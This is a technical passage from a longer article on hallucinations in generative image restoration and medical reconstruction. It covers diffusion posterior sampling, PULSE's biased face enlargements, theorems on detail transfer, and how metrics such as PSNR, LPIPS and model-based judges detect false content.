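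Their work also shows that a network without random inputs can produce realistic outputs by becoming very sensitive to the measurement. In a toy problem, the scene is a point in a disc, and the measurement gives only its horizontal position. One program sets the height using a wave that oscillates rapidly across the disc, so its outputs nearly fill the disc and look random. But moving the measurement by about 3% of the disc's width can move the output from the top edge to the bottom, so the program is effectively using tiny differences in the measurement as random numbers. A GAN trained on the same problem behaved similarly, and became less realistic when the researchers made it more stable.

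Whether an added detail counts as a hallucination also depends on what the detail is. A misplaced blade of grass raises the squared error but need not be a hallucination under the definition of Jin and colleagues, while a false lesion may raise the error less. In their face tests, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad measured the angle between a face-recognition network's descriptions of the restored face and the true one. Two of the older methods, RestoreFormer and DifFace, had nearly the same PSNR, at 24.6 and 24.8 decibels, but their average angles were 32 and 46 degrees. DifFace was slightly more accurate by PSNR but much worse at preserving the person's identity. Average distortion can therefore miss errors in identity, which matter most in a photograph of a suspect.

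If a measurement fits several scenes that differ in important ways, a program that has to show one of them crisply will sometimes show the wrong one, even if its outputs don't have the right distribution. For the smudged plate, most of the risk comes from having to print a single crisp digit, which is wrong at least half the time. Requiring the right distribution adds only 12.5 percentage points to that risk.

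### A scan and a holiday photograph

If a doctor will see only one image from a scan, the theorems support using squared error, since any other output has a higher expected error. But that image can hide rare findings. The earlier spot, which had a posterior probability of 9%, appeared with a brightness of 9 instead of 100. With ten draws from the posterior, there is about a 61% chance that at least one would show the spot at full brightness.

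A model that samples the posterior can provide both kinds of image. The average of K draws has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/K) · V, so averaging ten draws brings the error to within 10% of the minimum. The hospital could show that average alongside several individual draws, which seems better than presenting one draw as the scan.

Hospitals also need to check for false content directly. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of accelerated MRI with a reconstruction network called Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts. In two patients, these could have been mistaken for disease. The comparison shows that images can have good overall quality and still contain new errors, though it does not separate the effect of the network from that of the faster scan.

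For a holiday photograph, realism is usually worth some loss of accuracy. *FixAnything* (2026), on cleaning up views of three-dimensional scenes, argues that invented content is useful for filling in unseen regions and becomes a failure only when it contradicts the observations. That standard is reasonable for gravel or leaves but too lenient for a street sign, because a blurred photograph may be consistent with a wrong name. The theorems do not help here, since they average over the whole image and do not imply that errors will fall on the leaves instead of the sign. A developer who wants signs and faces to be right has to give them extra weight in the objective.

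Running a model repeatedly can reveal some of its guesses. *FixAnything* describes running its model five times and measuring how much each pixel changed. The quarter of the pixels that changed least had a PSNR of 25.7 dB, compared with 14.4 dB for the quarter that changed most.

Developers may not have to choose the balance between accuracy and realism during training. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) describes a single network with a setting that moves its output from the posterior mean towards a realistic image. The paper proves that the output follows the exact curve of Freirich and colleagues when the network removes noise from Gaussian scenes with the same variance in every direction, and reports a similar smooth change with photographs of faces. A phone with such a setting could produce a realistic image of a deer and a cautious one of a suspect, but someone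 would have to tell it which kind of subject it was photographing.

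## Agreement with the measurement and its limits

A phone or a scanner never has the true image, but it always has the measurement. Developers can therefore penalise any output that disagrees with it:

data-consistency loss = ‖A(x̂) − y‖²

To check an enlarged photograph, the program shrinks it again and measures its distance from the original small photograph. Developers can add this distance to the training loss, so that the network learns to produce outputs that agree with their measurements. The program can also compute the distance for an unfinished picture during generation and use its gradient to steer the next step. This guidance works with a network trained only on clean images, so the network doesn't need retraining when the forward model changes.

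### What the loss leaves free

Suppose a camera records only the average of two pixels, a and b, and the average is 5. The loss is ((a + b)/2 − 5)², which is zero for (5, 5), (0, 10) and (10, 0) alike. The gradient doesn't help to choose between these pairs either, because it is the same for both pixels. Following it raises or lowers them by the same amount, so the difference between them stays as it was in the draft. A draft of (4, 4) ends up at (5, 5), and a draft of (0, 8) ends up at (1, 9).

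When an image is enlarged eightfold per side, the measurement leaves 63 of every 64 dimensions unconstrained. A network trained on this loss alone could reduce it to zero by copying each low-resolution pixel into an 8×8 block, without learning anything about what photographs look like.

Perfect agreement is also the wrong target when the measurement is noisy. In denoising, the forward model leaves the scene unchanged, so the only output with zero loss is the noisy photograph. A good output should differ from the measurement by about the amount of the noise.

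### Diffusion posterior sampling

Diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS, is a popular way to guide a diffusion model with a measurement. Chung and colleagues introduced it in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022). It works as follows:

1. The program starts from pure static.
2. The network estimates the noise ε̂ in the current noisy image u, and the program works out the matching clean image, x̂₀ = (u − √(1 − γ) · ε̂) / √γ.
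3. The program takes an ordinary diffusion step, as if there were no measurement.
4. It passes x̂₀ through the forward model and computes ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖².
5. It works backwards through the network to find how this distance depends on each pixel of u, and shifts the new image by ζ times that gradient to reduce the distance.
6. It repeats all this from the noise estimate onwards, at lower and lower noise levels, until the picture is clean.

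The gradient passes through the network, so correcting the average brightness can also change the free dimensions in whatever way the network has learned to associate with that brightness.

The approximation is in the distance. By Bayes' rule, the score of the posterior is the score of the prior plus the gradient of log p(y | u). The network supplies the prior's score. The other term is difficult, because p(y | u) is an average of p(y | x) over every clean scene x that the noisy image could still become. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, point out that estimating this average by sampling would take many extra diffusion runs at every step. DPS replaces all those scenes with their mean:

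p(y | u) ≈ p(y | x̂₀)

Early in the process, this mean is a blur that matches no real scene.

One pixel of the striped shirt is enough to show the resulting error. Suppose the pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200, and a camera whose noise has a standard deviation of 50 levels measures 200. The true value is then about 3,000 times as likely to be 200 as 0. The table compares how hard the exact formula and the approximation push the pixel towards 200, in units of 100 · √γ / (1 − γ):

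| Network's current estimate | Exact push | DPS push |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.16 |

The correction DPS applies is four times too strong before the estimate has settled. Once the estimate has drifted to almost black, the correction is about a twelfth as strong as it should be, so the pixel may stay black despite a clear measurement. Developers can adjust the strength ζ, but no single value fixes both errors.

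Burns and Fridovich-Keil studied such errors by replacing the prior with a finite set of training images, so they could calculate the exact push. Depending on ζ, DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight partway through. The final images could then be typical of the prior but contradict the measurement, or fit the measurement but have no support in the prior. Some related methods that replace the single mean with a Gaussian distribution tended to settle on one kind of image too early. The errors occurred even with a linear forward model, Gaussian noise and a single-peaked posterior, as long as the prior had several peaks. The pixel in the table is one such case.

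*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that DPS comes closer to maximising a posterior than to sampling from one. If so, ten runs would vary less than ten true posterior draws, and a hospital using those runs to look for a rare spot would be more likely to miss it.

More exact samplers exist for linear forward models. The sampler in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) splits the image into independent patterns, which the forward model records at different strengths. If a pattern stands out enough from the noise, the sampler takes it from the measurement and adds the right amount of noise for the current step. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the diffusion model. In most of the tasks tested, this sampler did best on at least three of four scores. But even an exact sampler has to use the prior to fill in the waves that an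 MRI scan skips.

### PULSE and the pixelated Obama

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, made agreement with the small photograph their standard of correctness. To avoid the blur of pixel losses, the researchers set out to find a single realistic face that shrinks to the input. They used StyleGAN, an existing GAN that turns a list of random numbers z into a face G(z), and searched for a z that satisfies

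‖A(G(z)) − y‖ ≤ tolerance

The search starts from a random z and follows the gradient for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds. StyleGAN may produce unrealistic faces from vectors unlike those it received in training. Those vectors contained d normally distributed numbers, and when d is large, nearly all such vectors have a length close to √d. PULSE therefore searches only the sphere of radius √d.

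Forty people gave PULSE's eightfold enlargements of faces an average of 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.92 for the best earlier method and 3.74 for real photographs. At 64-fold enlargement, PULSE scored better than the real photographs on NIQE, an automatic measure of naturalness. All of its faces matched the small photographs within the tolerance. But none of these tests measured whether the face belonged to the right person. At 64-fold enlargement, there are 4,096 unknown values for each known one, and different random starts produced visibly different faces that all shrank to the same picture. Menon and colleagues presented this variety as an advantage.

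Duke University's announcement of PULSE, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (Duke Today, 2020), warned that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person". The same month, someone put a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through Face Depixelizer, an online tool built on PULSE, and got back an image of a white man. According to VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem In a Nutshell*, Obama was still recognisable in the input. The Verge's 2020 article on the tool and AI bias reported similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

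Menon and colleagues responded with a section on bias in their paper. They acknowledged that their first public code returned a face even when the search had failed to find one that agreed with the input, so the image of the white man may not have matched the input when shrunk. But failed searches did not seem to be the main cause. On a more balanced collection of faces, the search succeeded for 79.2% of photographs of Black people, 83.4% for white people and 90.2% for Latino people. Changing the radius of the sphere or trying more random starts made no apparent difference. The most likely source was StyleGAN itself, and they cited an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces represented white people and 10.1% Black people. AI Weirdness' *Depixellation?* reports that they also pointed to the standard benchmark for comparing face-enlarging methods.

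The success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a search succeeds if it finds any face that shrinks to the input, even a white man's face when the original photograph showed a Black man. A more balanced training set would probably have made such changes less common, but it would not have recovered Obama's face, since many other Black men's faces would fit the same pixels. People recognised Obama because they had a different prior, in which a famous face is much more likely than a stranger's.

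### Detail transfer

PULSE's errors might seem to come from a skewed training set and a crude search. However, Iagaru and colleagues proved that errors of this kind affect a very broad class of methods. They use the word decoder for any method that turns a measurement into an image or a set of images. Their main results rest on four assumptions:

- The forward model is continuous, and the noise it adds is always smaller than a known limit ε.
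- The realistic scenes form a bounded set.
- The decoder's outputs all belong to that set.
- The decoder is consistent, meaning that A(x̂) is always within ε of y. (One of the results below does without this.)

They call a hallucination a detail transfer. Let x be the true scene and d a false detail, such as the change that turns a handwritten 4 into a 9. A decoder with one output per measurement transfers d to x, with size η, if x + d is a realistic scene and, over some range of noise, the output is within η of x + d and at least η from x. The output must equal x + d exactly for at least one of these noise values.

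A consistent decoder can transfer only details that barely change the measurement. The true scene and the output both fit the same y to within ε, so A(x + d) and A(x) differ by at most 2ε.

Whether the decoder transfers d to x depends on its accuracy on the other scene, x + d. If η is at most half the size of d, the transfer happens if and only if, over a corresponding range of measurements of x + d, the decoder's error never exceeds η and at least one output is exactly right. This is because a measurement of the 4 with one noise pattern can be identical to a measurement of the 9 with another. If a network accurately turns this measurement into a sharp 9 when the digit was a 9, that same accuracy makes it hallucinate a 9 when the digit was a 4. The conditions can also be used to test for hallucinations without the true scene.

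Iagaru and colleagues also give an upper limit on the size of a transferred detail, called the worst-case kernel size. It is the largest distance between any two realistic scenes that could have produced the same measurement. A consistent decoder with realistic outputs can't exceed this limit, because its output and the true scene both belong to the feasible set. If the two-pixel camera has negligible noise and the only realistic scenes are (0, 10) and (10, 0), the limit is √200, or about 14.1.

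For a tiny photograph of a face, this limit is large enough that the generated image could show a different person. It is also hard to calculate. A finite collection of images may not include the two scenes that are farthest apart, so an estimate based on it can be too low. In tests with brain scans and satellite images, some errors were larger than the estimated limit.

Another theorem states that some false details are unavoidable. Take a measurement whose feasible set contains more than one scene, and let η be any size smaller than half the largest distance between scenes in the set. A decoder with realistic outputs must transfer a detail of size η to at least one of these scenes if either of the following holds:

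- It is too stable, so that its outputs stay within η of a single image however the noise changes the measurement.
- It is consistent and too concentrated, so that its outputs for this measurement all lie within η of one another.

If two possible scenes are 14.1 apart, every image is at least about 7.1 from one of them. A decoder whose outputs cluster around one image must therefore miss one of the scenes by at least that much. Adding noise to the training inputs, a common way to make networks more stable, does not solve the problem.

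The details that Iagaru and colleagues describe as small are small only relative to the feasible set, and half the distance between two possible faces may be large. But we cannot tell from the theorem how often the error will occur. In the clearer photograph of the licence plate, the digit was a 1 with a probability of about 91%. A program that always printed a 1 would transfer a false detail whenever the digit was really a 0 or an 8, which would happen less than a tenth of the time.

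A decoder can avoid the theorem's conclusion by returning both (0, 10) and (10, 0), since its outputs are then not concentrated. This is another argument for showing a doctor several posterior draws instead of one. The decoder can also avoid the conclusion by giving up realism and returning (5, 5). In the satellite tests, a diffusion model's outputs were often close to the middle of the estimated feasible set, which Iagaru and colleagues interpret as a way of abstaining from sharp images.

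The theorems build on a result for linear forward models that Gottschling and colleagues proved in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). If a method accurately recovers two scenes whose difference lies close to the null space, it must be unstable, and some inputs will make it add false features or remove real ones. The method can only distinguish such scenes by tiny differences in the measurement, which noise can easily imitate. Iagaru and colleagues extended this work to nonlinear forward models and added the necessary conditions.

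In their MRI experiments, they took details from brain scans, kept only the part that lies in the null space of an eightfold accelerated scan, and blended it into other scans. This let them add or remove blood vessels, or add a cyst, while barely changing the measurements, and the altered scans still looked realistic. A standard reconstruction network missed these changes. A larger mass, however, left a clear trace in the measurements, so a consistent decoder could not have invented it.

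The assumptions are harder to satisfy in practice. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so someone has to choose ε. There is also no general way to check that an output belongs to the set of realistic scenes. Finally, the distance measure must be sensitive to the details that matter, so the experiments measured errors only in small regions of interest.

### Revising the prior's step

If false details come from the prior, one remedy is to avoid prior steps that depend too much on the exact starting point. To this end, Jin and colleagues modified DPS with a method called Robust Prior Update (RPU). At each noise level, RPU finds the direction in which the diffusion model would move the image and takes a small trial step the opposite way. It then runs the model again from this trial position and applies the resulting movement to the image as it was before the trial step. The clean estimate compared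 with the measurement also uses the model's output from the trial position, but the rule for correcting disagreement is the same as in DPS.

The tests of RPU used 1,000 faces and 1,000 varied photographs from ImageNet. For the last column, readers compared the RPU and DPS versions with the true image. The figures count the images for which a majority preferred RPU, a majority preferred DPS, or neither.

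| Task | PSNR, DPS → RPU | FID, DPS → RPU (lower is better) | RPU / DPS / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, missing square | 19.72 → 20.40 | 45.4 → 50.4 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | 17.71 → 17.84 | 33.5 → 36.6 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Faces, motion blur | 18.56 → 18.69 | 35.9 → 39.1 | 23 / 5 / 972 |
| ImageNet, missing square | 21.00 → 21.06 | 94.5 → 98.2 | 20 / 16 / 964 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur | 20.41 → 20.51 | 84.0 → 87.3 | 8 / 3 / 989 |
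| ImageNet, motion blur | 19.80 → 19.95 | 81.3 → 85.7 | 5 / 6 / 989 |

The best result was for faces with a missing square, where RPU won 91% of the cases with a clear preference. But there was no clear preference for 89% of the images. On ImageNet, the differences in preference were small enough to be due to chance.

In every task, RPU improved accuracy and worsened realism. Moving along the tradeoff curve towards the posterior mean has the same effect, and Jin and colleagues note that RPU's images can look slightly smoother. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from softening all detail rather than removing only false detail. Comparing RPU with a slightly blurred version of DPS would help to separate these two explanations.

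### Choosing better measurements

No sampler can determine what was under a missing square. Iagaru and colleagues conclude from their theorems that avoiding these hallucinations requires smaller feasible sets, which means changing the forward problem. Jin, Li and Li (2026) tried this in *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems* by changing what the scanner measures while keeping the solver fixed.

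In the simplest test, a DPS-style solver had to reconstruct a handwritten digit from only some of its rows. Given every fourth row, it turned one 9 into a plausible 7 that fitted those rows. The solver's errors changed when it received the same number of rows from different places.

To explain this, Jin, Li and Li treat the realistic images around the true one as a smooth surface. Moving along the surface leads to other realistic images, and some of these movements change the measurement more than others. Let α be the change in the measurement per unit of movement in the least visible direction. In the simplest case, the output differs from the true scene only along the surface, and the prior does not favour it over the true scene. The error then satisfies

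‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2 · √(‖noise‖² + solver error) / α

where the solver error is how far the solver falls short of minimising its objective. As α approaches zero, the bound becomes useless, because a neighbouring realistic image gives almost the same measurement. The theorem assumes that the output is already near the true scene, so it may not cover an error as large as turning a 9 into a 7.

They used this idea to choose measurements during a scan. The scanner collects some initial data, and the solver produces several possible images from them. The program then finds the main differences between these images and selects the additional measurements that would best tell them apart. For the two-pixel camera, measuring the left pixel would show which image is correct, while measuring the average again would not help.

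With 11 of a digit's 28 rows, this method had a relative error of 0.150, compared with 0.203 for the best evenly spaced pattern and 0.183 for a fixed pattern designed on the same principle. In simulated CT scans of digits from 14 angles, it reduced the error only slightly, from 0.323 with evenly spaced angles to 0.315.

The MRI test used 100 cases at sixfold acceleration. Each pattern had the same number of lines of wave measurements, including a fully recorded block of the coarsest waves:

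| Choice of the remaining lines | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 33.2 |
| Evenly spaced at first, then adaptive | 35.1 |
| Irregular, denser near the coarse waves | 38.2 |
| Irregular at first, then adaptive | 38.8 |

Adapting the scan to the patient gained 0.6 decibels over the best standard pattern, or about 12% less squared error. Using that standard pattern instead of evenly spaced lines gained 5 decibels, so a hospital would benefit much more from a good standard pattern than from adapting the scan to each patient. The test measured average error and did not count false structures, so it is unclear how many of them the extra 0.6 decibels would prevent.

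The adaptive method also depends on the same prior that causes the hallucinations. If the training set contained no tumours, the solver's candidate images probably won't contain any either, and nothing will lead the program to choose measurements that would reveal one. The method also requires taking more measurements, which is possible with a scanner that can record another line, but not when the police need a better picture of a suspect and can't go back to take one.

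## How fidelity is measured

Most comparisons of training objectives use PSNR and a few other automatic scores. Some of these scores compare the output with the true image of the same scene, FID compares outputs with a collection of real images, and others use only the output.

### What each score compares

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For brightness values from 0 to 255,

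PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

so cutting the error to a tenth adds 10 decibels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the output with the true image in small windows and averages the results. In one window,

SSIM = (2·m·m̂ + c₁) · (2·cov + c₂) / ((m² + m̂² + c₁) · (v + v̂ + c₂))

Here m and m̂ are the mean brightness of the true image and the output, v and v̂ are their variances, and cov is the covariance between them. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. SSIM is 1 for identical images, close to 0 for unrelated patterns and negative if one pattern is the reverse of the other. For the shirt with vertical stripes (200, 0 / 200, 0), the two scores are:

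| Output | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes, too bright | 22.1 | 0.98 |
| Vertical stripes with a smudge | 19.1 | 0.95 |
| Plain grey | 8.1 | 0.01 |
| Horizontal stripes | 5.1 | 0.00 |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel off | 2.1 | −0.99 |

Both scores rank the shifted vertical stripes last, below stripes that run in the wrong direction. That ranking would suit the forensic examiner with the torn scrap, but few other people.

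LPIPS, which is more tolerant, passes both images through an image-recognition network and scales the responses at each position to unit length. It then squares the differences between the two images' responses, weights them by how much they matter to human judgements of similarity, and averages over all positions. DISTS, the feature distance that tolerates small shifts in texture, also needs the true image. So does VIF, which uses information theory to estimate how much of the true image's information survives in the output.

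FID compares two collections. A recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the program calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features for the real images and for the outputs:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. With a single feature, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

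No-reference scores use only the output image. NIQE measures how far the image's local statistics are from those of natural photographs, MUSIQ predicts the quality rating people would give it, and CLIP-IQA uses a network trained on captioned pictures to estimate whether it looks more like a good photo or a bad one.

### The shuffling test

A useful measure of faithfulness should give a much worse score if we shuffle a model's restored images so that each is compared with the wrong test scene.

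| Score | Compares the output with | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM, VIF, LPIPS, DISTS | the true image of the same scene | worse |
| Measurement consistency | the measurement | worse |
| FID | a collection of real images | unchanged |
| Average NIQE, MUSIQ or CLIP-IQA | no other image from the test | unchanged |

Shuffling the outputs among the inputs doesn't change FID, because the means and covariances it compares don't depend on the order of the images. It doesn't change the average no-reference scores either, because each output is scored on its own. In the brain-scan study where Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow lowered FID by about 69%, the reduction would have been just as large if every patient had received someone else's scan.

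A more restricted shuffle swaps outputs only between scenes with identical measurements, such as two shirts whose images both shrink to the same grey. Measurement consistency then stays the same too. The expected value of every other score, including PSNR, also stays the same because the program received the same input for both shirts.

### A lesion that hardly changes PSNR

PSNR passes the shuffling test but can barely change when an image contains an error that matters. Suppose an MRI reconstruction of 512 by 512 pixels has a PSNR of 32.0 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 41. The false spot from the earlier example, 10 by 10 pixels and 100 levels too bright, adds 3.8 to the mean squared error and lowers PSNR to 31.6 decibels. A spot of 5 by 5 pixels that is 50 levels too bright lowers PSNR by only 0.03 decibels.

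One remedy is to measure the error only where it matters. In an otherwise perfect scan, the larger spot gives a PSNR of 42.3 decibels for the whole image but 8.1 within the spot. Iagaru and colleagues use distances of this kind, which can combine several regions R:

distance = (Σ ‖x − x̂‖ᵖ over the regions R)^(1/p)

A larger p gives more weight to the worst region. But someone has to choose the regions, and a false lesion can appear outside them.

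### People as judges

People can notice a changed face or sign without anyone telling them where to look. Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, collected such judgements for 723 enlarged photographs. They shrank photographs fourfold, damaged them to varying degrees, and enlarged them with two GANs (BSRGAN and SwinIR) and three diffusion models (StableSR, SeeSR and PASD). At least 12 people compared each output with the original and answered yes or no to the question "Does the high-level semantic fidelity change between the two images?" The researchers discarded answers from people who repeatedly failed on obvious cases. Each image's score is the share of people who answered yes.

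The question covers lost details such as text and QR codes, altered structures such as faces, and changes to the whole subject, such as a man on a quad bike becoming a parakeet. It does not cover misplaced grass. Scores clustered near 0 and 1, which means people mostly agreed.

SeeSR, which had scored well for visual quality in earlier tests, did not preserve content well. Rocafort and colleagues blame the part of the model that describes the small photograph in words and uses that description to guide the enlargement, because errors in the description lead to errors in the enlargement. StableSR's pictures were less attractive but mostly kept the original content. The two GANs also often scored badly, because their outputs were so blurred that people could not recognise what was there. Blur can therefore lower a model's score on this test, although most definitions of hallucination do not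 include it.

The researchers then compared the automatic scores with people's answers on the 20% of images they had set aside. The rank correlation was 0.81 for VIF, 0.79 for DISTS, 0.77 for LPIPS, 0.54 for SSIM and 0.45 for PSNR. No-reference scores did far worse. They rate an image without comparing it with the original, so an unfaithful image can still score well. CLIP-IQA had a correlation of 0.14, and the correlations were below 0.10 for all three scores from a model built to judge whether AI-generated images look natural and make sense.

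Rocafort and colleagues conclude that large general-purpose vision networks do better than the older scores. Like LPIPS, their method compares the features of the output and the original, but it uses networks that respond more to what a picture shows. The evidence depends on the type of correlation. Without further training, DINOv2 reached a linear correlation of 0.89, against 0.75 for VIF, but no network beat VIF's rank correlation. Training on the other 80% of the data raised the best rank correlation to 0.84, but with only about 145 test images, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

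All these correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice. The researchers chose images spread evenly across a range of similarity to the originals, as measured by one of the vision networks they later tested. Images that vary this much are easier to rank than several outputs from one good model.

### A model as judge

Panels of a dozen people are too slow to check every new model, so *Hallucination Score* uses GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI. GPT-4o receives the small photograph, the enlarged output, the true image and a prompt with criteria for hallucination. It returns a score from 1 (severe changes) to 5 (little or no hallucination) and an explanation.

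To validate the score, 11 people rated 276 outputs from PASD, SeeSR and StableSR on the same scale. For each image, the researchers compared how far GPT-4o's rating and each person's rating were from the average human rating. GPT-4o fell within the normal range of disagreement between people. This result is encouraging, but the test is fairly weak. A judge that gave every image the same middling score would be useless for choosing between models, yet it could also stay close to the average human rating if most images were middling.

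GPT-4o then scored a full set of about 3,000 photographs enlarged by four models, and the researchers compared its scores with those from older metrics. None of the older metrics correlated strongly with GPT-4o's scores. The rank correlations were 0.25 for squared error, 0.22 for SSIM, 0.17 for LPIPS and 0.02 for DISTS. They were negative for MUSIQ (−0.23) and sharpness (−0.22), so sharper and more attractive images tended to contain somewhat more hallucination. Features from CLIP had the highest correlation, at up to 0.35.

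Li and colleagues point out that a model used as a judge may itself hallucinate, reporting changes that are not there or overlooking real ones. Its written explanation does not rule this out, since it comes from the same model. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

GPT-4o would have other limits as a judge even with better vision. The prompt's definition counts a difference from the true image only to the extent that a person would recognise it as out of place. The false plaque in the enlarged CT scan looked like real anatomy, so an ordinary rater would probably have accepted it, as would a judge that agreed perfectly with ordinary raters. GPT-4o's agreement with people on everyday photographs is therefore little evidence that it can check scans. GPT-4o also received the true image. Without it, GPT-4o would have to accept the horizontally striped shirt, as would any person.

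### Test images with known errors

Experts are not a reliable standard for scans either. In the study where two experts reached an agreement of only 0.30, Kim and colleagues also asked two experts to tell deliberately falsified brain images from ordinary reconstructions. The experts were right 50.5% of the time. The researchers therefore built a test set using a program that recorded where it put the errors in the images it made, so nobody has to judge what is false.

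The HalluGen program modifies diffusion posterior sampling. To make an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the measurement, it reverses the usual correction inside chosen patches. To make an extrinsic one, it keeps the correction but pushes the patch away from the true image, both in pixels and in the features of a vision network. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like a brain. The program then measures the size of the change and tries again if a patch fails.

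The data set has 4,350 images from 1,450 brain MRI slices. Each slice has an ordinary DPS reconstruction, a version with intrinsic hallucinations and a version with extrinsic ones. Each hallucinated version is 256 by 256 pixels and contains one to three false patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide. Inside these patches, the overlap between the tissue outlines in the output and the true image fell from 0.86 to about 0.36.

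Kim and colleagues then measured how well existing scores separate false images from ordinary ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a score rates a randomly chosen hallucinated image as worse than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table sets the results for extrinsic hallucinations beside the two studies of photographs:

| Score | Rank correlation with people (Rocafort and colleagues) | Rank correlation with GPT-4o (*Hallucination Score*) | AUC for extrinsic hallucinations (Kim and colleagues) |
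|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR or squared error | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| LPIPS | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| VIF | 0.81 | not tested | 0.50 |

LPIPS and DISTS match human judgments well on whether the content of a photograph has changed, but they are no better than chance at detecting small false patches in brain images. This is probably largely because the errors are so small. A patch 20 pixels wide covers 0.6% of the image, and the squared error in the false patches was about twice that of an ordinary reconstruction. If the rest of the image had an ordinary error, one patch would lower PSNR by about 0.02 decibels. PSNR varies much more than that from one brain to another.

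PSNR did slightly better on intrinsic hallucinations, with an AUC of 0.59. A multi-scale version of SSIM reached 0.79 on them but only 0.21 on extrinsic ones, which would mean that it usually scored the false image higher. The 0.21 is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with the very small difference the paper reports between the two groups' average scores.

Kim and colleagues propose a score called SHAFE that gives the worst patches more weight. It blurs both images slightly, so that sharpness alone earns no credit, and uses a vision network to find the difference δᵢ between output and true image in each patch i. It then takes a weighted average:

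SHAFE = Σ wᵢ · δᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(δᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(δⱼ/τ)

A small τ concentrates the weight on the largest differences. For example, suppose 99 patches have a difference of 0.05 and one has a difference of 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.058, barely above the 0.05 it would be without the bad patch. With τ = 0.1, the bad patch gets 95% of the weight and SHAFE is 0.76.

On extrinsic hallucinations, three versions of SHAFE reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75. HalluGen makes these errors by changing the features of networks such as DINO and MedSAM, so the test may favour the two versions that compare features from the same families of network. The third version, which uses the older recognition network ResNet-50, did nearly as well. But on 300 hand-labelled real outputs, it reached only 0.58, the same as PSNR, while the DINO version reached 0.79. So the choice of features seems to matter at least as much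 as the weighting.

The test set is also incomplete, because HalluGen produces only weak errors in smooth regions, where the diffusion model tends to remove them. This matters because a false lesion in smooth tissue is one of the errors a radiologist would most want a score to detect.

### Without the true scene

Of the scores that passed the shuffling test, only measurement consistency can be computed without the true image. A hospital assessing a scan doesn't have that image, so the usual proposal is to run a generative model several times and treat pixels that vary between runs as doubtful. Iagaru and colleagues warn that this variance may be miscalibrated if the model's outputs stray from the true range of scenes. A hallucination could then vary little between runs and appear reliable.

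A wrong prior can have the same effect. In the example of the smudged licence plate, suppose the training plates contained no 8s, although 0, 1 and 8 are equally common on the road. A model that has learned its training data perfectly will print 0 in two thirds of its runs and 1 in the rest. The user will see that the digit is uncertain but will still be misled, because a third of these smudges are 8s and the model will never print one.

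Developers can test calibration on scenes they know. If a model samples the posterior correctly, the squared error of the average of many runs should equal the variance between runs. If pixels with a variance of 25 have a squared error of 100, the model is overconfident. Passing this test shows only that the variance can be trusted for scenes like those tested.

Li and colleagues' CHEM also uses known scenes. It scores how far the true texture falls outside intervals around the model's output. It measures texture with wavelets or shearlets, separately for each place, scale and direction, so averaging the scores over a test set gives a map of where the model tends to go wrong.

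Computing that distance requires the true image, so CHEM is a way to choose between models before anyone uses them. The interval widths depend only on the model and the new measurement, so a hospital could display them beside a scan. The intervals are guaranteed to cover the truth at a set rate, such as 90% of the time, but only on average, and only if the new patient comes from the same population as the known examples. If one patient in 1,000 has a lesion in a certain place, the intervals can miss every such lesion and still cover the truth 90% of the time.

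Li and colleagues tested networks that sharpen images of galaxies and enlarge photographs. Models with similar accuracy sometimes had different levels of hallucination, so pixel error alone would not have shown which model had less.

They also describe an earlier measure, the hallucination index of Tivnan and colleagues (2024). It is the Hellinger distance between the distribution of a model's reconstructions and a reference distribution with no hallucination, taken from the process that adds noise to images in diffusion training. The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The calculation treats both distributions as normal, so it cannot distinguish a pixel that is always 0 or 200 from one that varies smoothly around 100 with the same spread, although only the second is ever grey. Like FID, the index describes a model as a whole and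 does not show which part of an image is wrong.

### How far apart the possible scenes are

Iagaru and colleagues take a different approach that does not depend on any particular model. Given a measurement, their algorithm estimates how much the realistic scenes behind it could differ:

1. It passes every image in a large collection through the forward model.
2. It keeps the images whose results match the measurement to within the noise.
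3. It finds the two remaining images that are farthest apart.

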